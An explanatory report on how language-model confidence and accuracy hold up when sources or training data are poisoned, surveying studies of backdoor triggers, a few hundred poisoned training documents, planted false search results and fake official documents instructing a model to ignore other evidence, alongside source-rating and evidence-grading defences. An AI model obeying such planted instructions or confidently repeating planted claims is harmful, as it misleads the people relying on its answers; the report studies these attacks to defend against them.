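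ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 questions with four options each. Some were spatial puzzles or precise calculations, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% every time would expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

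Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of the newest. Larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation.

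*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among answers, using 99 trivia questions and two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. Agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of only 0.765 and 0.790, respectively, because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three further answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

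With so few errors, these figures could easily change in a larger test. Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked another, equivalent question about the same answers, confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of them.

Good results on trivia may not carry over to the long, untidy documents that analysts read. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave three models 350 real reports about hacking groups, averaging about 3,000 words each. The models were inconsistent and overconfident, although nobody had tampered with the reports. A report on one group often mentions others, and the models confused them.

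Newer models may do better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, and found that newer proprietary models gave verdicts that matched their stated confidence more closely than older models did. The newer models are therefore more self-consistent, but they could still be wrong more often than their confidence suggests.

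### Why calibration depends on the mix of inputs

A model is calibrated only for a particular mix of inputs. It learns from that mix which features of a question or page usually accompany a correct answer, and an attacker can change the mix.

Suppose a model judges reports of factory closures, half of which are true. Precise details, such as a date and the name of a broken furnace, appear in 60% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. A detailed report is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 86% likely to be true, and a well-calibrated model assigns it that probability.

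Suppose that half of the false reports come from an attacker who always includes such details. The details then appear in 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55% of false reports, so a detailed report is only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.55) = 52% likely to be true. The model still assigns it 86%, because the report looks the same as before.

More generally, let w be the share of similar-looking inputs that somebody has poisoned. The model's accuracy on all of them is

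(1 − w) × accuracy on honest inputs + w × accuracy on poisoned inputs

If an honest page and a planted page have the same words, a model that sees only the text has to give them the same confidence. That confidence can be right for one value of w but not for all of them, and the attacker chooses w. The hidden controller of the regional news site had a similar effect on the factory story.

### Poisoned training data

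Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that an attacker can change a model's uncertainty without changing its answers. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions so that a hidden trigger in a question would make the models less certain. The option each model rated most likely stayed the same. With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the other. These rates count any rise in uncertainty, however small, as a success. The researchers tried to repair one model with further training on clean questions, but the attack still worked every time.

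This attack lowered models' confidence in their answers, which could also help a deceiver. If the factory really had closed, its owner might want an assistant to report the closure with so little confidence that nobody acted on it. But the attacker had to train the model directly, which someone who can only publish web pages can't do.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an attacker who can only add documents to the training data. Earlier work had assumed that such an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for large models. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained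 a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A larger training set therefore doesn't dilute this kind of attack. In a separate test, where a trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Gibberish is easier to notice than a false claim in good prose, and 250 documents might not be enough to make a model assert a particular falsehood whenever the subject comes up. The largest model tested is also small by current standards.

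In 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that models whose training data included a small amount of medical misinformation gave more harmful answers, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights planted false medical facts while performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

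None of this work shows what happens to calibration. Zeng and colleagues came closest by measuring how evenly a model spread its probability over the options and how many options it could not rule out. But they didn't compare confidence with accuracy, as a measure such as the ECE does. Souly and colleagues measured whether the trigger worked, and the *Nature Medicine* study measured harmful answers and benchmark scores.

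Researchers could test this directly by planting a false claim in the training data, asking the model about it in many ways, and comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. The model would probably state the falsehood about as confidently as a true fact learned from a similar number of pages, because nothing in training marks which pages are deceptive. An ordinary calibration test would probably miss the problem, just as the Canadian analysts' average score could have hidden a few planted forecasts.

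### One false page at the top of the results

Poisoned reading material is easier to study, because researchers can ask the same question with and without a false page. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four artificial webs containing 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The companies and laws in them were fictional, so a model had to search for the answers. For each question, the researchers placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first search results. They told the model to be sceptical and compare sources, and it could search again and read anything else it found.

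| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave it as $2.5 million, but the planted article gave $8.7 million and called the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read only the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. An evaluator following the Admiralty Code would have given the true figure a 1, because several sources supported it separately, and the planted one a 5.

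The models barely searched more when the results contained a false article. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools an average of 6.61 times per question with a false article and 6.45 times without one. Stated confidence stayed high, and both the ECE and the Brier score got worse for the four models in the table. Shah and Ozgur plot these scores but don't list the values, so the exact loss of calibration is less clear than the fall in accuracy.

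People using the same search tool got 98% of the questions right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur use this result only to show that the questions were answerable, which is sensible because the human test covered just 50 questions from one of the four webs. People also answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered the right answer from their first attempt. The models are also old (GPT-5 dates from 2025), and current models may resist a single false article much better.

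Other ways of measuring confidence can also fail. *When Context Bites* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, assigned higher probabilities to the words of its answers when it was given poisoned passages. Ten answers to the same question also agreed more closely. This may be because a planted passage states its answer outright, while clean pages often require the model to infer it. A user who found agreement reassuring would trust the poisoned answers more than the clean ones.

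### When a confidence threshold makes things worse

Software can use a model's confidence as a filter, acting on answers above some threshold and asking a person about the rest. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) with fast decision models, which choose an action from a list and attach a probability to it without writing out any reasoning. Such a model can control a web browser, choosing each click in a fraction of a second. The models tested were Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14 from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, and Microsoft Decision-1.

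The researchers gave each model 1,440 small calculations based on numbers on a web page. Each page also had a comment from an outsider, and they changed only this comment. It was harmless, asserted a wrong answer, or gave a false account of what the numbers meant. The correct numbers were always on the page.

With harmless comments, the models averaged 91.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026. The average ECE rose to 0.37 when the comment gave a wrong answer and to 0.36 when it gave a false meaning.

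| Model | ECE, harmless comment | ECE, wrong answer | ECE, false meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Luna Decisions | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

TypeSafe trained the Jev models to give calibrated probabilities, and they do so on harmless pages. Jev 1.14 looks robust in tests that use only wrong answers, but it has the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four when the comment gives a false meaning. Easy calculations were more vulnerable to false meanings, because the models did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong numbers, while hard ones were more vulnerable to wrong answers, which the models couldn't easily check.

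Each cell of the next table gives the number of Jev 1.13's decisions that passed a threshold and the share of those that were wrong.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Harmless comment | Wrong answer | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,440 (5% wrong) | 1,440 (63% wrong) | 1,440 (63% wrong) |
| 80% | 1,251 (0.7% wrong) | 924 (75% wrong) | 700 (84% wrong) |
| 95% | 1,091 (0.2% wrong) | 484 (96% wrong) | 350 (91% wrong) |

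The filter worked well on harmless pages, but on poisoned pages it kept most of the errors and rejected many correct decisions. When the comment gave a wrong answer, 76% of the model's wrong decisions passed the 80% confidence threshold, compared with only 43% of its correct ones. The size of the effect varied between models.

Retraining Jev 1.13 to expect attacks would make it underconfident on harmless pages. If half the pages carried a wrong answer and the model couldn't tell which, a confidence of 66% would be right on average, but 29 points too low for harmless pages and 29 points too high for poisoned ones.

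Warnings gave mixed results. Telling Jev 1.13 to weigh outside comments cautiously reduced the success rate of wrong answers from 62% to 44%, but raised that of false meanings from 61% to 67%. Telling it to ignore outside information cut the combined success rate to 10%. But an assistant that has to find out whether a factory has closed can't ignore outside information, because it has nothing else to go on.

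A little reasoning helped much more. Luna Decisions has the same underlying model as GPT-6 Luna, a chat model that can reason before it answers. With the cautious instructions, Luna Decisions got 38.5% of 96 poisoned tasks right, while GPT-6 Luna got 95.8% right after reasoning for fewer than 30 tokens on average. Luna Decisions took an average of 0.29 seconds per answer, compared with 1.94 seconds for GPT-6 Luna. Only about half of the gain came from reasoning, because GPT-6 Luna scored 68.8% with reasoning switched off.

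Reasoning could work here because the correct numbers were on the page. It gives less protection when the page contains nothing to check a claim against. Reasoning also slightly increased the acceptance of rumours in the two small models that Hu and colleagues misled with true posts. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna only on accuracy, so their comparison doesn't show whether reasoning restores calibration.

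### False building rules

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building standards by searching official guidance. This master's thesis covers one system with one language model, but it measured calibration directly. Planted passages led the system to give the attacker's figure on 33 of 150 target questions. In a later test, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

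The ECE rose from 0.104 with clean documents to 0.309 with poisoned ones. The AUROC fell from 0.650 to 0.489, so the ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The fall in AUROC is firmer evidence than the rise in ECE, which depends on how the researcher converts a rating such as 4 into a probability. However, the ratings were not very informative even with clean documents.

With poisoned documents, the model gave its top confidence rating to 75% of its answers, down from 95% with clean ones. But it lowered its ratings for right answers about as readily as for wrong ones, and the share of top-rated answers that were right fell from 91.4% to 61.6%.

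Readers got even less warning from the wording of the answers. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points in the thesis's main comparison, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points and hedges remained as rare as before.

In He's thesis, a separate program also checked whether the cited passages supported each answer. When no filter removed unregistered documents, the program's confidence had an AUROC of 0.21, meaning it usually rated wrong answers above right ones. The planted passages did support the wrong answers, so the program was working correctly. An assistant that checks its answers only against the pages it has cited could therefore become more confident in a falsehood.

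### Confidence that follows the evidence

A model could instead learn to adjust its confidence to the evidence it has. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train models to do this with a method called SuffiCE. They give a model the same question with different parts of the evidence, such as a patient's history with or without a biopsy result. The model answers ten times from each selection, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its confidence. Before answering, the model chooses whether to answer now or seek more information. Training adjusts the probability of "answer now" until it matches the target.

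Ordinary calibration doesn't require confidence to follow the evidence in this way. A model that is right 10% of the time with half the evidence and 90% of the time with all of it could state 50% confidence in both cases and still be perfectly calibrated.

Some test questions required three facts, each leading to the next. A model given only the first two was right 6% of the time, and its confidence was 71% before training and 16% afterwards. Across four models and three sets of questions, two of them medical, SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained models. The score was also 5% to 28% lower than with a simpler correction that rescales a model's confidence without changing which questions it is most confident about. The AUROC rose by up to 0.16.

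In SuffiCE's main experiments, Li, Shung and Stadie left out some of the evidence but added no hostile evidence, such as forged test results or false articles. In the questions with three facts, they replaced the missing evidence with harmless paragraphs on related subjects. The method therefore teaches a model to notice a gap in its evidence, and a deceiver can fill that gap. An assistant that had learned to wait for a statement from the factory's owner might become confident as soon as it found a forged one.

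Researchers could add planted pages to the training evidence. The model would then learn to be less confident in the kinds of page that had misled it, and its confidence would be calibrated as long as attackers kept using those kinds of page in the same proportions. But if a planted page reads exactly like an honest one, training on the text cannot teach the model to tell them apart. The model would need information from outside the page, such as who published it and whether anyone else had observed the same thing.

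## Do source ratings and graded reports make AI answers more reliable?

A retrieval system can check who published a page before the model reads it, and rank the page lower if the publisher looks unreliable. In a small test, this brought in many more relevant pages but kept out few planted ones. Systems that track disagreement between pages have reduced unsupported answers more, although a planted page can mislead them too. Ratings may also help readers if the answer explains them.

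### Rating pages before the model reads them

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version of this. They gave each type of source a fixed score, called a reliability prior (λ):

| Type of source | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report by an organisation | 0.70 |
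| Blog | 0.50 |
| User post | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The system first finds the 15 documents most similar to the question. It then multiplies each document's similarity by the score for its source type:

new score = similarity × λ

The system gives the model the five documents with the highest new scores. It has to start with more than five, because reordering the same five would not change which documents the model gets.

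Suppose a user's post about the factory has a similarity of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.40, while a government notice has a similarity of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.90. The post scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and the notice scores 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, so the notice moves ahead. That helps if the notice is about the closure, but if it is about the factory's car park, the system has promoted a reliable page that doesn't answer the question. The notice gets the same score in both cases because the formula combines relevance and reliability in one number.

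The test used ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them false. After reranking, the share of the top five documents that were on topic rose from 48% to 72%. Across the ten questions, false documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places before reranking and 14 afterwards. Their number fell for four questions, rose for two and stayed the same for four.

The rise to 72% is a little odd, because a publisher's reputation doesn't determine what a document is about. The reputable documents in this small collection may have matched the questions better. Either way, the figure measures relevance rather than truth.

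The method also depends on accurate labels. All ten false documents in the main test were labelled "AI-generated" or "user post", which gave them low scores. An attacker could raise a false page's score by labelling it as government advice, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false documents with better labels were harder to keep out.

These scores are also much cruder than an Admiralty letter. The regional news site would get 0.75 as established news whatever its record was, even if a short seller controlled it. The two sites that copied its story would also get 0.75. A source of unknown type gets 0.35, which treats a lack of information as a bad record. The Admiralty code uses F to avoid this.

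### Keeping disagreement visible

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried adding trust ratings to a method that looks for disagreement between documents. The method splits an answer into separate claims, checks each claim against every retrieved document, and reports a conflict when one document supports a claim and another contradicts it.

The researchers tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With ordinary search results, the models got 80.9% to 84.9% of the questions right. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts and asked the models to answer again, the range rose to 83.2% to 89.0%.

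Pointing out the conflicts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.60% to 85.03%. In a preliminary test on this model alone, it then rated how trustworthy each document was before answering again, and its accuracy rose to 85.19%, or about one more right answer in 600. The model produced these ratings itself, so better ratings might help more.

Conflict feedback can also mislead models. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. It then switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing it was illegal too.

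Hossain and colleagues designed EvidentialRAG to account for disagreement between retrieved passages. A small model reads each passage, extracts the answer the passage supports and estimates how strong the evidence is. The system merges answers that mean the same thing, then combines the evidence with a variant of Dempster's rule that treats 60% of any conflict as ignorance. If the resulting uncertainty is below 0.35, the main model answers directly. Between 0.35 and 0.65 it explains the disagreement, and at 0.65 or above it declines to give a definite answer.

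In the earlier example of two contradicting sites, the conflict was 0.49, and the weight both left undecided was 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. EvidentialRAG would calculate an uncertainty of 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.38, so it would report to the user that the sources disagree.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on questions with ambiguous or contradictory search results. They compared it with Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks whether retrieved passages are good enough and takes corrective steps if not.

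| Measure | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts that the answer handled properly | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Questions it declined to answer definitely | 25.1% | 39.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.154 | 0.122 |

Some of the improvement probably came from answering less often, but the answers were also more accurate overall. The advantage over Corrective RAG disappeared with the ordinary version of Dempster's rule, which discards conflict, because 45.6% of answers then contained an unsupported claim. On ordinary questions the two systems were about equally accurate. Both used Llama 3 models from 2024, which are weak by current standards.

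EvidentialRAG treats every passage as equally reliable and has no check for copying. If the factory story and its two copies each give a weight of 0.7 to "stopped", the uncertainty is only 0.3³ = 0.027, so the system would report the closure without a warning.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different conflict, between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training. The method estimates the support from each separately and assigns some weight to ignorance. Training then emphasizes examples where the two disagree and the retrieved evidence looks strong. The aim is a model that answers when it has good grounds and otherwise replies "I don't know".

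With the Qwen3-8B model, ERA scored 0.545 on a measure that balances good answers against good refusals, compared with 0.465 for the next best method. Nearly all of the gain came from better answers, since the scores for refusals alone were almost the same (0.520 and 0.517). With Llama 3.1-8B, both answers and refusals improved. But a model that finished training before the factory story appeared has no stored knowledge of a closure to compare with the story, and ERA does not rate the site that published it.

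### One false document in three

The tests of EvidentialRAG and ERA used conflicting or noisy text, but not an attacker trying to beat the method. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test for that. It has 638 claims on subjects such as politics, medicine and history. For each claim, a model reads three documents and chooses one of six verdicts: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The researchers replaced none, one, two or all three documents with poisoned ones.

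They used four kinds of attack and four ways of checking claims. In the table, "altered" means that the attacker changed an important detail, such as a date or an amount, in a genuine document. "Instruction" means a fake official document in which the attacker tells the model to ignore other evidence and give a certain verdict. The figures are the share of verdicts that were exactly right with GPT-5.4.

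| How the model checks the claim | No poison | One altered | Three altered | One instruction | Three instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement (Direct) | 50.2% | 38.7% | 18.2% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Arguments for and against (RAFTS) | 51.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| Each fact separately (SAFE) | 49.2% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Several stages of assessment (STEEL) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% | 52.5% | 42.8% |

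The scores are low even without poisoning, partly because "mostly true" counts as wrong when the right verdict is "true". STEEL performed well against planted instructions but lost much of its accuracy when given altered facts. A developer who tested it only against planted instructions would think it much safer than it is.

RAFTS, which writes out both sides of an argument, did worst when one document was altered. With partial credit for near misses, its score fell less sharply, from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100, so it may have moved towards verdicts such as "half true" instead of reversing its answers. Writing out an argument based on a planted document could make a settled question look open.

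Altered documents did the most damage on average across the two models in the study. They would also be hard to catch with source ratings, because they keep the style and apparent origin of a genuine source. Fetching the page again from the publisher's own site would expose the change, unless the attacker controls that site. Wang and colleagues did not test a reranker based on source types, so it is unclear how well one would perform.

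### The cost of trusting fewer sources

A stricter approach is to let the model read only vetted sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measures the drawbacks of this restriction. It studies an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of a referendum scheduled for August 2026 on resuming membership talks.

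Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles in the service's archive and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They judged that 91.5% of the web answers and 48.5% of the archive answers addressed the question. When the archive had nothing suitable, the model usually reported this.

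Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the archive answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could mark a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but an archive article only as outdated. The coverage gap is also wider than it would usually be for a vetted collection, because nobody had updated this archive since 2013.

When the archive did cover a question, its answers were good. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers rated 89% of the archive answers and 85% of the web answers as accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. They considered 87% of the archive answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers.

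Readers could not easily have spotted the weak sources from the writing. Web answers with a source that reviewers had marked as weak did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read or how often they addressed the question.

A less restrictive option is to give the model a list of trusted sites and ask it to prefer them. Einarsson and colleagues ran the web searches with and without such a list in the instructions. The list raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. A service that wants to limit its sources to the list would need software to enforce it, which would cause the same loss of coverage as the archive.

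### What officials want to know about an AI finding

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when an AI system contributes to a report. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. For the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to findings from an imaginary AI classifier during a simulated threat to an election.

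The senior officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They were more willing to trust a finding when non-AI sources supported it. They had more confidence in AI for detecting that something had happened than for explaining why. They would use it to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

Such support counts only if it is independent. If the AI system learned of the factory's closure from the regional site's story, finding that story adds no evidence.

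Hughes and colleagues recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, develop standard wording for the limitations of AI-derived intelligence. They also wanted guidance on when a report should mention AI. Participants generally thought that most finished reports need only state that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for accounting for its errors. Decision-makers who want technical detail could ask for it.

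To simplify that detail, the study also proposes that the analyst reduce the technical measurements to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose a probability term and write the statement of analytic confidence. This is convenient for a busy minister, but it rates the model and not the documents it was given, so a model with an excellent record could still be summarising a planted story. The study did not cover attacks on AI systems.

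Research on AI for open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material, has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that most of the work was on collecting and analysing information, with much less on verifying and reporting it. More than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it, finding a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. Researchers had tested systems that choose their own tools and steps, but only in settings where nobody was trying to deceive the systems.

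### A graded answer about the factory

The factory story shows what a more informative answer could look like. The example below keeps the earlier prior and error rates, with a 5% chance that a deceiver controls the regional site. The assistant could present its answer like this:

| Part of the answer | Text for the user |
|---|---|
| Probability | There is about a 57% chance that the factory has stopped production. |
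| Source reliability | F. We have no checked record for the regional news site that published the story. |
| Claim credibility | 3. The story fits a known fall in orders, but nobody has confirmed it separately. |
| Evidence lineage | Three sites carry the story, but two of them copied the first. |
| Assumptions | The site is about as accurate as similar sites, and there is a 5% chance that somebody planted the story. |
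| What would change this | Watch the gate for an hour. If no lorries leave, the chance rises to 84%. If one does, it falls to 25%. |

The line on evidence lineage affects the number most. If the assistant had treated the three sites as independent and honest, it would have put the chance of a stoppage above 99%.

The assumptions need their own line because the source is rated F. The assistant doesn't know the site's error rates, so it has used rates from similar sites, and the user should be able to disagree with that choice.

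The claim grade is the easiest part for a deceiver to influence, because a planted story can be written to fit what readers already know. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small language model wrote fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professionals rated the fakes as true about as often as the genuine reports.

The number is also clearer than "likely", which readers tend to take as a higher figure.

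Most users won't want to read six lines for every question. Hughes and colleagues suggest putting technical detail in a second layer, but Wintle and colleagues found that readers gained little from a table they had to click to open. The answer's first sentence should therefore give the most important warning, such as "There is about a 57% chance that the factory has stopped, based on one unconfirmed report." The grades and assumptions can follow for anyone who needs them.

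The tests of rerankers and conflict detectors measured documents and answers, but not users' decisions. To test this format, researchers would give some users the graded answer, others only the probability, and others three links. Some of the stories would be planted. They would then compare how often each group decided correctly, for example on whether to order parts elsewhere.

### Grading the AI as a source

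If an analyst pastes the assistant's summary into a report, the assistant needs a grade too. NATO's doctrine lets evaluators grade a sensor by its known accuracy, and an AI system can be graded similarly. The grade should describe how faithfully the system reports what its sources contain, because the reporting is the part of the work it does itself.

Suppose the assistant's summary mentions a stoppage 98% of the time when the site has reported one, and 2% of the time when it hasn't. If the summary mentions one, someone who reads only the summary should put the chance of a stoppage at 54%, slightly below the 57% for someone who reads the story itself. The chance is lower because the summary adds a small risk of error and no new evidence about the factory.

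A reader who mistook the assistant's record of faithful summaries for accuracy about factories would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 and a probability of 92%. The assistant's grade must not replace the grades of its sources, because an A for faithful summaries would hide the news site's F.

The report should therefore cite and grade the original story, and separately record which AI system and version summarised it and what it was asked. Two assistants summarising the same story still count as one source. If an assistant answers from memory and can't identify where the information came from, the underlying source gets an F, however good the assistant's track record is.

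Some findings don't come from a single page. For example, an AI system might compare thousands of shipping records and conclude that deliveries to a factory have stopped. The system has done part of the analysis, so its past accuracy on similar comparisons matters more. But the shipping records still need their own grade, because somebody could have falsified them, and the conclusion needs to be checked against evidence that doesn't rely on those records.

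An AI system should also be graded separately for each task. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two tests of cybersecurity skill. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. On a test based on analysts' real work, from sorting articles to writing a report, none of the models tested were good enough at the more complex tasks. Newer models may do much better, but a high exam score is still weak evidence that a model can write a reliable report.

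A grade based on clean documents would also be too high wherever somebody might have planted material, as STEEL's drop in accuracy showed. A new version of a model should start again at F for each task until somebody has tested it, because behaviour can change a lot between versions.
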